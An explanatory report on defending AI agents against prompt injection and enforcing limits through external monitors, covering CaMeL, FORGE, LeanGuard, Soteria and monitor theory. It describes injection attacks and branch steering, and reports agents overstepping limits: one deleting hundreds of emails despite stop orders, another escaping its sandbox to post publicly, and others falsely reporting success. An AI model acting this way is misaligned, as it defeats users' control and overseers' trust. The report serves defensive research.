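The traveller has access to an input if she can read it. She knows its origin if she knows who wrote it and how it reached the model, and she knows its influence if she can tell whether it changed what the assistant did. She can have some of these without the others. For example, she can open the client's e-mail and check the sender's address without learning whether the assistant picked Thursday's flight because of that e-mail or because of an old calendar entry.

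Prompt injection exploits this gap. A language model receives its context as one long sequence. Markers show which parts come from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's words priority. Training doesn't guarantee that priority, so the model may still treat a sentence in an e-mail as though the traveller had typed it. An attacker can therefore manipulate the assistant without breaking into it, by writing something it will read, such as a notice that change fees are now payable to a new account.

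Telling the model to be careful is weak protection. Palumbo and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini that had an e-mail tool, access to classified files and a prompt warning it not to leak data. They asked it to summarise an outside document that contained a fake demand for a compliance audit. In all five trials, the agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker.

Newer models are better at resisting instructions that attackers hide in tool results. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 949 tasks containing such attacks, adapted from the widely used AgentDojo test. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the last figure does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune. The attacks were a fixed set, and in a large public competition,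 attackers who could adapt their methods had some success against every frontier model tested.

Even a traveller who read every input could not tell which of them influenced the model's choice, because the model computes its output from the whole context and does not record which parts affected it. If she asks the assistant for its reasons, it generates the answer from the same context, so the injected text may have influenced that too.

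A program can test whether untrusted text influenced an action by rerunning the agent. AttriGuard, one of the defences in Li and colleagues' comparison, reduces the text's influence in the rerun and checks whether the agent still proposes the same tool call. The reruns take time, and Li and colleagues note that the method may misjudge legitimate actions in long tasks. The test has to weaken any commands in the text while keeping its facts. In the rebooking example, if the rerun left out the client's e-mail altogether, the agent would no longer propose the new flight, because the e-mail is the proper reason for booking it.

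### Instructions that drop out of a long session

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task produces more than that, the harness has to shorten the record. It can drop the oldest messages, cut down long tool results, or have a model replace them with a summary, as Codex does when it compacts a conversation.

Suppose the traveller first says "don't touch the hotel". After forty fare searches, the harness replaces the early messages with a summary that includes her need to reach a meeting on Thursday but omits the hotel instruction. She may still see the instruction when she scrolls up, but the model no longer receives it, so the transcript on her screen does not reliably show what the assistant is acting on. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* lists preserving constraints over long tasks as an open problem in the field.

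One simple remedy, included in AgentDojo, is to restate the user's task after each batch of tool results. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, this raised the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 79.0% to 83.7% and cut the attack success rate from 25.2% to 14.1%. These tasks are short, so the original request was probably still in the context. The gain therefore suggests that the request's position in the context also matters.

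A more robust remedy is to keep the request, or rules derived from it, outside the model's context. CaMeL and FORGE both do this and also track where data came from.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Simon Willison's proposal of 2023 to divide an agent between two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe how it works:

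1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no mail or documents. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that sets out the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model does not see the untrusted results.
3. When the program needs something from a piece of text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a specified form, such as a date and time.
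4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others carries their labels along.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policy functions that examine the tool, its arguments and their labels. They either allow or deny the call.

For the rebooking, the program might look like this:

```
mail  = latest message from the client
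time  = quarantined model: the new meeting time in mail
fares = flights that arrive before time
hold the cheapest fare in the same cabin
```

The e-mail can change the time the program uses, but it can't authorize new actions. If it also asks the assistant to pay a change fee to a new account, the assistant won't pay, because the program has no payment step and the quarantined model can return only a time.

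The harder case is a program that does include a payment. The traveller may have asked the assistant to pay whatever fee the change requires, and the program may take the account number from the e-mail. The plan then matches her request, but the attacker supplies the payee. Nikolaou and colleagues give a similar example, in which a plan extracts a coworker's address from channel messages and writes to it. Separating the two models does not help here, but the labels do, because a policy can accept a meeting time from an e-mail and still require every payee to come from the traveller or her employer's records.

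The protection therefore depends on how labels pass from one value to the next. CaMeLoT, an extension that checks the program before it runs, ranks sources from most to least trusted: text in the program, the user's parameters, tool results, and output from the quarantined model. A computed value takes the label of its least trusted input. If the program builds an account number from a trusted bank code and an e-mailed suffix, the account number is trusted only as much as the suffix.

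### What CaMeL gains and costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policy functions, which shows what the fixed plan achieves on its own. They split each task among several agents, each with its own CaMeL. The average attack success rate across the five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%.

All the remaining successful attacks happened when one agent passed text to another. In the researchers' example, a coordinating agent asks a database agent for information on job applicants, has it summarised, and tells a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database survives in the summary, which the notification agent receives as part of its own instructions. Its planning model therefore treats the attacker's sentence as a trusted request and plans an additional e-mail to an outside address. The text's origin was known until the text passed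 between agents. When the researchers sent untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model could not read, no attack succeeded.

On a set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered agents' success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. For example, an ordinary agent that finds an airport closed can look for another one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allows for it.

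A fixed plan can also continue after a step returns the wrong data. In several runs, an agent could not find data for the exact equipment or dates requested and returned data for similar ones. The coordinating program had no step to check for the difference, so it used the substitute. Similarly, if a flight search returned Friday's fares because Thursday was full, the program could place a hold on a Friday flight unless it compared the dates.

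### FORGE: checking the chain of events

FORGE, a system from Palumbo and colleagues, lets the agent plan as it goes. It records what happens and checks each consequential action against the whole chain of events that may have led to it.

The software around the agent reports every message, tool call and tool result to FORGE, which stores them as points in a graph. An arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. FORGE treats every message in the model's context as a possible influence on the next output. This overstates influence but avoids guessing which messages affected the output.

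Before an action takes effect, FORGE evaluates rules written in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. A basic set of rules against leaks reads, in words:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that carries a secret.
- Deny an action that sends data outside, is tainted and carries a secret.

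The first two rules refer to themselves, so they follow a chain of any length. If the assistant reads a planted e-mail, opens the traveller's passport file and then tries to write to an outside address, the message depends on both earlier events, so FORGE blocks it. A denial overrides any rule that would allow the action. In the test with the bogus compliance audit, FORGE stopped the leak in every trial and let the agent complete its legitimate task.

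If everything in the context counts as an influence, then once the rebooking assistant has read the client's e-mail, all its later actions are tainted. A rule against consequential actions in a tainted context would stop it from holding any fare, even though the traveller asked it to act on that e-mail.

Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote a finer policy that checks individual arguments. If a tainted action sends something to a destination, that destination must come from the user's request, a record the operator maintains or another trusted source. The user must also have requested the kind of effect the action has, such as a deletion or a cancellation. For many actions, the specific target must also come from the user or the operator's records, or follow from a criterion the user gave. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, for example, FORGE identifies that file from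 the file list and compares it with the agent's choice.

This policy rejects an e-mailed payee if the account number appears only in the e-mail, because that number has no trusted origin. It accepts the new meeting time, because FORGE's rule for calendar entries requires only that the user asked for an entry. The rule does not check the target, because the important parts of an entry are its title and time, and the policy has no trusted values to compare them with.

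### Results on AgentDojo

The table gives results, as percentages, from two sets of AgentDojo experiments. The two FORGE rows and their baseline include the repeated request. The "whole-context rule", from an earlier system called FIDES, forbids consequential actions once the context contains untrusted text.

| Experiment | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
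|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues, GPT-4o | Repeated request only | 83.7 | 72.5 | 14.1 |
| | FORGE, whole-context rule | 33.2 | 34.4 | 0.6 |
| | FORGE, argument rules | 62.5 | 63.8 | 0.9 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-max | None | 66.3 | 55.2 | 21.2 |
| | CaMeL | 43.1 | 45.2 | 0.0 |
| | AttriGuard | 61.2 | 55.3 | 0.0 |
| | ToolFence | 64.3 | 62.1 | 0.0 |

FORGE let the agent finish nearly twice as many tasks when it checked tool-call arguments instead of the whole context, with about the same security. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if the monitor blocks them. Excluding those, the attack success rate under the argument rules falls to 0.2%. The remaining attacks got the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer, which involves no tool call for FORGE to check.

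Li and colleagues compare CaMeL with rival defences on the same model. In their own system, ToolFence, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tools, effects and argument sources before the agent starts, and a conventional program enforces the list. If the agent needs something not on the list, a separate model decides whether the request justifies adding it. This flexibility explains much of the difference in completed tasks. In a test on another benchmark, removing the additions lowered task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, and removing the checks on arguments raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

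The two halves of the table are not directly comparable, because the models and attacks differ and Li and colleagues did not test FORGE. They also ran CaMeL as a rival to their own design, on a weaker model than the ones Peters-Gill and colleagues found worked best with it. A current model would therefore probably lose less than the 23 points CaMeL lost in their test. A score of zero applies only to the kind of attack in AgentDojo. On AgentLAB, where attackers spread their material across several records that the agent encounters during a long task, attacks succeeded 35.2% of the time against CaMeL and 29.4% against ToolFence.

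### When a permitted fact steers the choice

Some of those long attacks planted false options that looked like legitimate next steps. Tracking where information came from gives little protection against this, because the agent is supposed to use that information.

Suppose the traveller's request leads to a program with one branch that holds a new flight if the client still wants to meet in person, and another that cancels the trip if the meeting has moved online. An attacker who writes "let's do this by video instead" makes the assistant cancel the trip without adding an instruction or a new step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) named this branch steering. Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, built 101 tasks to measure it in agents that operate applications through their screens. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the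 time against standard agents and 89.5% of the time against agents with separate planning and reading models.

Those agents lacked the labels and policies that CaMeL adds. But policies are harder to write for agents that work through a screen, because a policy can check the payee of a payment but can't evaluate a click without information about what is under the pointer.

Labels can also go missing when a program branches. For example, a program might start with the 11 a.m. flight and switch to the 7 a.m. flight only if an e-mail says the meeting is in person. If an attacker writes in the e-mail that the meeting will be by phone, the program keeps the 11 a.m. flight. No step has changed that value, so it may keep its trusted label even though the e-mail determined the outcome. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this kind in CaMeL's interpreter. *On the Relative Security of Prompt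 Injection* (2026) shows formally that labels cannot protect every plan if they follow data but not the program's branches.

A stricter standard, called noninterference, would rule out steering altogether. Apart from runs that never finish, it requires that

P(actions | request, u) = P(actions | request, u′)

for any two versions, u and u′, of the untrusted input. In other words, nothing in the e-mail may change the probability of any action. An assistant that met this standard without exceptions would be safe from the planted e-mail, but it could not do its job, because a later meeting is supposed to lead to a later flight. Someone has to decide which facts may influence which choices, and an attacker can lie about exactly those facts.

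FORGE's argument rules have the same weakness. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for the best-rated hotel in Paris for certain dates, below a price limit. The attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel for the same dates. FORGE allowed that booking in three runs because the hotel is in the trusted catalogue and the policy has no rule that checks price or rating. A rule on price would have prevented this, since the user had stated her limit, but no such rule can establish when the client wants to meet.

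Sometimes the user is deceived before the agent starts, and her own request gives it false authority. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, ToolFence wrongly accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised proposals. All five came from a task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of her new landlord. The payee had the right origin because the account number came from the user.

Tracking still reduces what a person has to inspect. It can show the traveller that the whole new itinerary depends on one value, the meeting time, which came from a single e-mail. She can then ring the client instead of reading through her inbox. If nobody will ring the client, the employer can limit the damage a false fact could do. Zingrillo and colleagues propose doing this with a design called COBRA, which restricts in advance the parameters and destinations that each branch of a plan may use.

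## Limits the agent is told and limits enforced outside it

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to take no action until she said so, but it started deleting her mail. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the exchange. Over three minutes she asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, while it kept running commands to delete more. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of messages.

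Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox, where her instruction worked. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the instruction dropped out of the record at that point. The traveller's "don't touch the hotel" could be lost the same way. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

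Her explanation covers the first instruction but not the three orders to stop that she sent during the deletions. The instruction and the orders were all text for the model to read, and evidently no other part of the system required her consent before a deletion.

### Stated, trained and enforced limits

Yue relied on a stated limit, which is a sentence in the model's context. A trained limit is a tendency the developer built into the model, such as asking before spending money. With an enforced limit, a component other than the model checks each tool call and decides whether it runs.

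In an ordinary run, the traveller cannot tell whether the assistant asks before buying a ticket because she told it to, because its developer trained it to, or because the harness blocks any purchase she hasn't approved. The difference matters if the model stops asking, because only the harness would then block the purchase.

The user can make a stated limit as specific as she likes, but it may drop out of the model's context, or the model may not follow it. A trained limit doesn't depend on the context, but it is general because the developer doesn't know about details such as her employer's $200 limit. Training also makes a violation less likely without ruling it out.

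Developers of the most capable models still struggle to keep them within set limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack but got past the restrictions on its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company shelved its next model in September 2026 partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

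In the first of these cases, both the stated limit and the enforced one failed, so enforcing a limit outside the model is not enough by itself.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has a stricter standard for such a component, called a reference monitor. The monitor must check every relevant action, be impossible for the agent to alter, and be small enough for people to verify.

Checking every relevant action is called complete mediation, and it is hard to achieve when an agent has general tools. Yue's agent deleted mail by running terminal commands, so a check attached to a dedicated "delete message" tool would not have covered them. Similarly, the traveller's employer might check every call to the booking tool but forget that the assistant can also open a browser that stores her card number.

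*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks any tool whose effects it cannot determine, including general shell commands. This prevents many workarounds but also removes tools that agents find useful. The researchers state that their guarantee assumes complete mediation, meaning that every action goes through the system, and whoever installs it has to ensure this.

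The agent must also be unable to alter the evidence that the rules rely on. The medical-records rule fails this requirement because it relies on the agent's own statement of purpose. LeanGuard takes its facts from the underlying database and its own log of events, so writing in an e-mail that the traveller has approved a purchase does not affect the decision.

Verification is easier when the monitor is short and predictable. LeanGuard's rules for three customer-service businesses take up 583 lines of code, and Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always agree with a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. People still have to check that the rules match each company's written policy, because the proof does not cover that. A second language model that judges each action would not qualify as a reference monitor, because nobody can verify in advance how it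 will answer.

### One purchase through the check

Suppose the assistant has held a Thursday fare that costs $160 more than the original. A planted line in a search result claims that the traveller has approved the purchase and wants it charged to a different card. The model believes it and asks to buy the ticket. A monitor built like LeanGuard would handle the call as follows:

1. Call. The harness intercepts the request before it reaches the airline and treats it as untrusted data.
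2. Arguments. The monitor checks that the tool exists and that the fare, passenger and card fields hold valid values.
3. State. Trusted code looks up the fare's current price and the cards on the traveller's profile. The log supplies what the assistant has already bought and what the traveller has confirmed.
4. Rules. A permit lets the assistant buy tickets for this traveller. Three requirements apply: the increase is at most $200, the card is on her profile, and she has confirmed this purchase. A prohibition bars a second ticket for the same trip.
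5. Decision. The price passes, but the card and the confirmation do not, so the call never runs.
6. Feedback. The model receives the names of the failed rules and a hint, such as "ask the traveller to confirm the purchase".

The decision in step 5 follows a fixed formula:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurred)

The last condition covers missing data. Suppose the employer had written the price rule as a prohibition on fares more than $200 higher. If the airline's system returned no price, the program could not establish that the prohibition applied, so it would let the assistant proceed. LeanGuard instead treats the missing price as an error and refuses.

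After the refusal, the assistant can switch to the card on file, ask the traveller and resubmit the call, which then passes. LeanGuard records the purchase before sending it to the airline, so the assistant cannot buy a second ticket while the outcome of the first is still unknown.

Sankar and colleagues illustrate their system, LeanGuard, with a shop. An injected instruction leads the agent to try to charge the price difference on an exchange to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the charge because the customer has not confirmed and the card is not on her account.

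### Four designs

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) introduced AgentSpec, an early system of this kind, in *AGENTSPEC*. Each rule consists of a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In their example, an attempted bank transfer triggers the rule, and if the recipient is not a verified family member, the agent has to ask the user. An action that matches no rule goes ahead.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses checks called deterministic gates, which are simpler than LeanGuard's rules. A gate is a short Python function that reads the database and allows or rejects a call that would change it. For example, one gate rejects a call to cancel an airline reservation if the fare rules don't allow the cancellation. LeanGuard's rules are written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and they can refer to earlier events. A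 rule can require, for instance, that the agent has looked up a booking before changing it.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's plan before the agent calls any tool. A language model writes the plan with steps, branches and conditions, and a conventional program tests whether any path through it could break a rule. In one example, the plan for cancelling a reservation checks how old the booking is but not whether the passenger has already flown part of it. The program rejects the plan, and the model has to repair it. Since the agent may later depart from its plan, a monitor also checks each tool call.

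| System | Form of the rules | What the check can see | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Trigger, condition and response, in a small purpose-built language | The user's request, the proposed action and the run so far | Stops the agent, asks the user, runs a preset action or has the model reconsider |
| Deterministic gates | Python functions | The call, its arguments and the current database | Gives the model a reason |
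| LeanGuard | Permits, requirements and prohibitions in Lean 4 | The call, trusted data about the current state, and a log of earlier events | Gives the model the failed rules and a hint |
| Soteria | Logical formulas about single calls and sequences of calls | The whole plan in advance, then each call and the record of earlier ones | Shows the model the remaining steps of the checked plan |

LeanGuard can also search for a corrected call and prove that the rules allow it. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent tries to spend 70, the search can return a call that spends 40. Sankar and colleagues tried this on 252 recorded refusals that a change of arguments might fix, and it found an allowed correction for 88, typically in two milliseconds. They have not yet used it in live runs. A call that the rules allow may not be the one the user wants. If the rules stop an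 assistant from holding a $240 upgrade, the traveller may not want the nearest flight that costs $200 instead.

### What the tests found

Most of the tests use τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. Toolathlon consists of long tasks with files, documents and a terminal, and DTap tests agents against prompt injection. In the table, a task counts as completed if the outcome was right, even if the agent broke a rule along the way. Each arrow goes from the result without the guard to the result with it. The AgentSpec row comes from He and colleagues, who tested AgentSpec as a rival to Soteria.

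| System and test | Model | Violations | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 → 7 | 64.0 → 62.0 |
| Gates, airline | GPT-4o-mini | No count | 29.6 → 42.0 |
| Gates, airline | GPT-5.2 | No count | 61.2 → 71.6 |
| LeanGuard with feedback, airline, shop and telecoms | Five small Qwen models | At least 33 → 0 | 72.7 → 70.9 |
| LeanGuard with feedback, DTap | Five small Qwen models | 57.9% → 5.9% of direct attacks succeed | 53.1 → 12.5 |
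| Soteria, airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 → 0 | 64.0 → 88.0 |
| Soteria, shop | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 → 0 | 53.5 → 90.4 |
| Soteria, Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 → 0 | 30.2 → 18.6 |

The zero violation counts are less impressive than they look because LeanGuard and Soteria both count only calls that their own rules forbid, so a monitor that works as designed will always reach zero. While auditing the results, He and colleagues also corrected some of their rules and added others. Sankar and colleagues had a language model compare the runs with the full written policy, including parts that they had not turned into rules. It flagged 9.7% of the unguarded runs and 6.5% of those with LeanGuard and feedback. The judging model makes mistakes, but the comparison suggests that the rules left out a considerable share of the policy.

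AgentSpec's results depend heavily on who writes the rules. In the original tests, a household robot without AgentSpec carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With AgentSpec it carried out none, but Wang and colleagues had written the rules for these tests from descriptions of the risks being tested. When He and colleagues applied AgentSpec to airline policy, it reduced violations with all four models they tested but did not eliminate them for any model. It still did better than NeMo Guardrails, which has a language model judge each action. With Opus 4.6, that judge left the number of violations at 11.

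### Does enforcement make agents less useful?

In several of these tests, enforcement increased the number of tasks the agent completed, even though a refusal can leave an agent stuck.

The reason is that the airline's tools accept any well-formed call, even one that company policy forbids. Of GPT-4o-mini's failures without gates, 78% left wrong data in the database and produced no error message. The agent would wrongly cancel a reservation and report success. A gate that blocks the cancellation gives the agent another chance to reach the right outcome, which may be to refuse the customer.

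Reddy and colleagues checked whether the improvement occurred where the gates had blocked something. On the 26 tasks where a gate fired at least once, success rose by 19.2 percentage points. It rose by 5.0 points on the other 24, which could be chance. Weighted by the number of tasks, the two figures give the overall gain:

(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) ≈ 12.4 points

Repeating the test with three times as many runs gave 12.3. The researchers did not repeat it with GPT-5.2, whose measured gain of 10.4 points has a margin of error wide enough that the true gain could be close to zero.

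The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. That is hard to reconcile with the result of removing it from a set of five, which lowered success by only 2 points. Removing any of the other four raised success. In the shop test, where the tools themselves reject forbidden calls, a set of gates made no clear difference.

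Soteria's gains are larger, but enforcement explains only part of them because the agent also receives a plan. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini completed 48% with no help, 54% with an unchecked plan and 60% with the full system. Each increase is three tasks out of 50, so the split between the plan's effect and that of the rest of the system is rough. Planning also adds to the computing cost, and an airline task with Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without it.

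On Toolathlon, Soteria reduced the share of tasks that Opus 4.6 completed from 30.2% to 18.6%. However, He and colleagues report an improvement because they count only tasks completed without a violation, and that share rose from 11.6% to 18.6%. Which measure matters more depends on what the broken rules protected. Violation-free completion is the better measure for an employer who would rather have no new ticket than one that breaks company policy, while total completion is better if the rule was a formality.

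LeanGuard's results show the value of feedback. When the Qwen models were told only that a refused call had not run, they completed 68.9% of the tasks, a statistically significant fall from 72.7%. When they were given the failed rule and a hint, they completed 70.9%, and the difference from 72.7% could be chance. Even with feedback, agents met the missing requirement and carried out the action in only 9.1% of cases. Many refused actions had no permissible version, so this figure doesn't measure lost work.

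The steep fall on DTap has a simpler cause. Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change anything, and most of the legitimate tasks required changes. The telecoms tasks rarely did, and on those LeanGuard cut successful direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4% without harming legitimate work. An assistant that may only read mail and compare fares would be similarly safe but unable to rebook the trip.

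Enforcement therefore does little harm to the agent's task performance, and sometimes improves it, if the rules forbid only what the principal would count as a failure anyway. It does much more harm when the rules also forbid something the task needs.

### Knowing which limits are in force

A principal rarely sets all the limits herself. Suppose the employer's software blocks any ticket above $800 unless a manager approves it. The traveller has told the assistant to ask before it buys anything. Last month she also clicked "always allow" on the booking tool's permission prompt. That created a standing rule, which is a permission decision made in advance for a whole class of actions.

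Only her instruction to the model protects her from an unwanted $600 ticket, though she might think that two limits do. The employer's limit does not apply at that price, and the standing rule has turned off the tool's confirmation prompt.

Defaults matter as much as rules. If no rule mentions an action, AgentSpec and the gates allow it, while LeanGuard refuses it. The systems also differ when a check breaks down. Reddy and colleagues let a call proceed if a gate crashes, so that programming errors don't block legitimate work. For example, an employer might forbid non-refundable fares, and an airline might not state whether a fare is refundable. If the missing value crashes the gate, the assistant buys the ticket, whereas LeanGuard would block the purchase under the same written rule.

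The traveller needs to know whether a particular action would run, wait for her approval or fail, and which rule decides. A list of settings would not tell her this. The answer should come from the component that enforces the rules, since a separate summary can be out of date or leave out an exception. It should also mark any limit that exists only as an instruction to the model. She also needs to know who can change the rules, because an administrator could add an exception after she has checked.

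Trying an action out is another way to learn the limits, but it works better for enforced limits than for stated ones. Yue tested her stated limit on a small inbox before she relied on it. She learned little about how it would work on the large one, because the effect of a stated limit depends on what else is in the context. A deterministic check returns the same result for the same call in the same state, however long the conversation has been. If the monitor refuses a trial purchase on Monday, that is good evidence that it will refuse the same purchase on Friday, provided nobody has changed the rules or the facts they depend on.

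### Would a well-trained model need outside limits?

One might object that external enforcement only makes up for a temporary weakness in models. Developers could train models to remember and follow their instructions and to ask when in doubt, and a model that did so reliably would not need a monitor.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept a model within bounds for longer. Stronger models also tend to break fewer rules. On the 50 airline tasks, unguarded Claude Haiku 4.5 committed 28 violations and Opus 4.6 committed 11.

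But 11 is still a lot for a company that is responsible for each one. The gates also fired in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs, though some of those blocks may have been mistaken. Newer models may do better, but the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that more capable models don't automatically do so.

A principal would also have trouble confirming that a model had become reliable enough. Suppose the assistant makes no unauthorised purchase in 50 trials. A model that makes such a purchase in 6% of runs would still pass that test about one time in twenty, since 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. Detecting rarer failures takes far more trials, and a new version of the model would have to be tested again. The employer can, however, read the rule that caps the fare increase and test it separately from the model.

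Some errors come from false information rather than disobedience. In one airline task, the customer lies about the circumstances of a booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled the case correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. Reddy and colleagues argue that reminding the model of the rule cannot help, because the model is misled about the facts. This argument is not conclusive, since a better model could look up the booking itself, but the gate looks it up every time.

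If training were the only limit on a model, the traveller would have little real authority over it, even if it never failed her. The model would decide in each case whether the limit applied, and its developer would decide how the next version behaved.

The objection holds for harms that no check on tool calls can detect, such as those that some of DTap's attacks cause through the text of the agent's answer. In the customer-service and travel tests, these attacks succeeded in 30.2% of runs with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. An enforced rule can limit the assistant to an approved card and a $200 increase, but the traveller still depends on the model's training for a truthful account of what the assistant bought.

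## Which limits can be enforced before an action happens

An employer can enforce a $200 limit on fare increases because a program can check, just before a purchase, whether the purchase would break the limit. Some sensible rules cannot be enforced this way. For example, an employer might require the assistant to tell the client about any new flight. Buying the ticket does not break this rule, because the assistant may still send the message, and a program cannot establish at any later point that the assistant has definitely failed to send it.

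### What a monitor can do by stopping a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that follow a program's steps and halt it if the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that it can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

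- The policy judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- If the beginning of a run is unacceptable, every continuation is unacceptable too. The program might stop at any point, so the monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope of a good ending.
- Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, which means that every violation occurs at a definite point and nothing afterwards can repair it. For a run σ and a policy P:

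σ breaks P ⇒ for some n, every run that begins with the first n steps of σ breaks P

"Safety" is a technical term here, unrelated to danger. A ban on aisle seats is a safety property, and so is Schneider's example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second state it blocks any attempt to send a message.

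The first condition excludes rules about influence. Whether a secret influenced a message depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor can observe only the run that actually happens. The same problem affects noninterference, which requires that nothing in an untrusted e-mail change what the assistant does. Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, which also blocks messages that contain no secret.

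The third condition excludes promises without a deadline, such as a promise to tell the client eventually. Adding a deadline turns the promise into a safety property, but the monitor may still be unable to enforce it. If the message must go out within an hour of the purchase, halting the assistant does not stop the hour from running out. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. A limit counted in program steps is enforceable, because halting the program also stops the count.

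These monitors are easy to combine. If the employer's monitor and the traveller's both check every step, the assistant has to obey both policies, and each monitor can work independently of the other.

### What holding actions back adds

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) analysed monitors that can suppress single actions or insert new ones, as well as halt the program. They require a monitor to be sound, so that the actions it lets out always obey the policy, and transparent, so that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy. Soundness alone is not enough, because a monitor that blocks every action is sound.

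An edit automaton is a monitor that can both suppress and insert actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that it can enforce every safety property that a program can check and that permits doing nothing, as well as some policies that are not safety properties. It does this by holding back doubtful actions while the program runs as if they had gone through, then releasing them once the sequence is acceptable. Databases use a similar method when they keep a transaction's changes separate until the transaction is complete.

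One of their examples is a policy requiring any program that acts to eventually write an audit entry. This is not a safety property, because the entry could always come later. An edit automaton can hold back the program's actions until the program writes the entry. If the entry never comes, nothing takes effect and the policy still holds.

The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. A policy is a renewal property if an endless run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of the run's beginnings obey it. During a run that obeys such a policy, the monitor keeps reaching points where it can release the actions it is holding. A rule that every opened file must eventually be closed is not a renewal property. A program could open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. Every file is eventually closed, but some file is always open,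 so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release anything.

A monitor can hold actions back only if the program can continue without their real effects. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot pretend to send an e-mail, see how the program handles the reply, and then decide whether to actually send it. AI agents often depend on such real replies. The travel assistant needs the airline's answer before it can tell the client which flight the traveller will be on. For interactive programs that need a result before they continue, Ligatti and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that requires the monitor to let each acceptable action through before it considers the next.

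### A theorem for actions that cannot be undone

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies a standard of this kind to AI agents. Ray calls the check before each action a gate, a term that covers most of the enforcement systems described so far. The gate receives the proposed action, the record of actions already executed, and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list. It then allows the action, blocks it or replaces it with another. Once the gate allows an action, nobody can undo its effect.

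Ray defines the two requirements as follows:

- A gate is sound if the executed actions never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes.
- A gate is transparent if it lets every action through unchanged, step by step, whenever the whole sequence the agent proposes obeys the policy.

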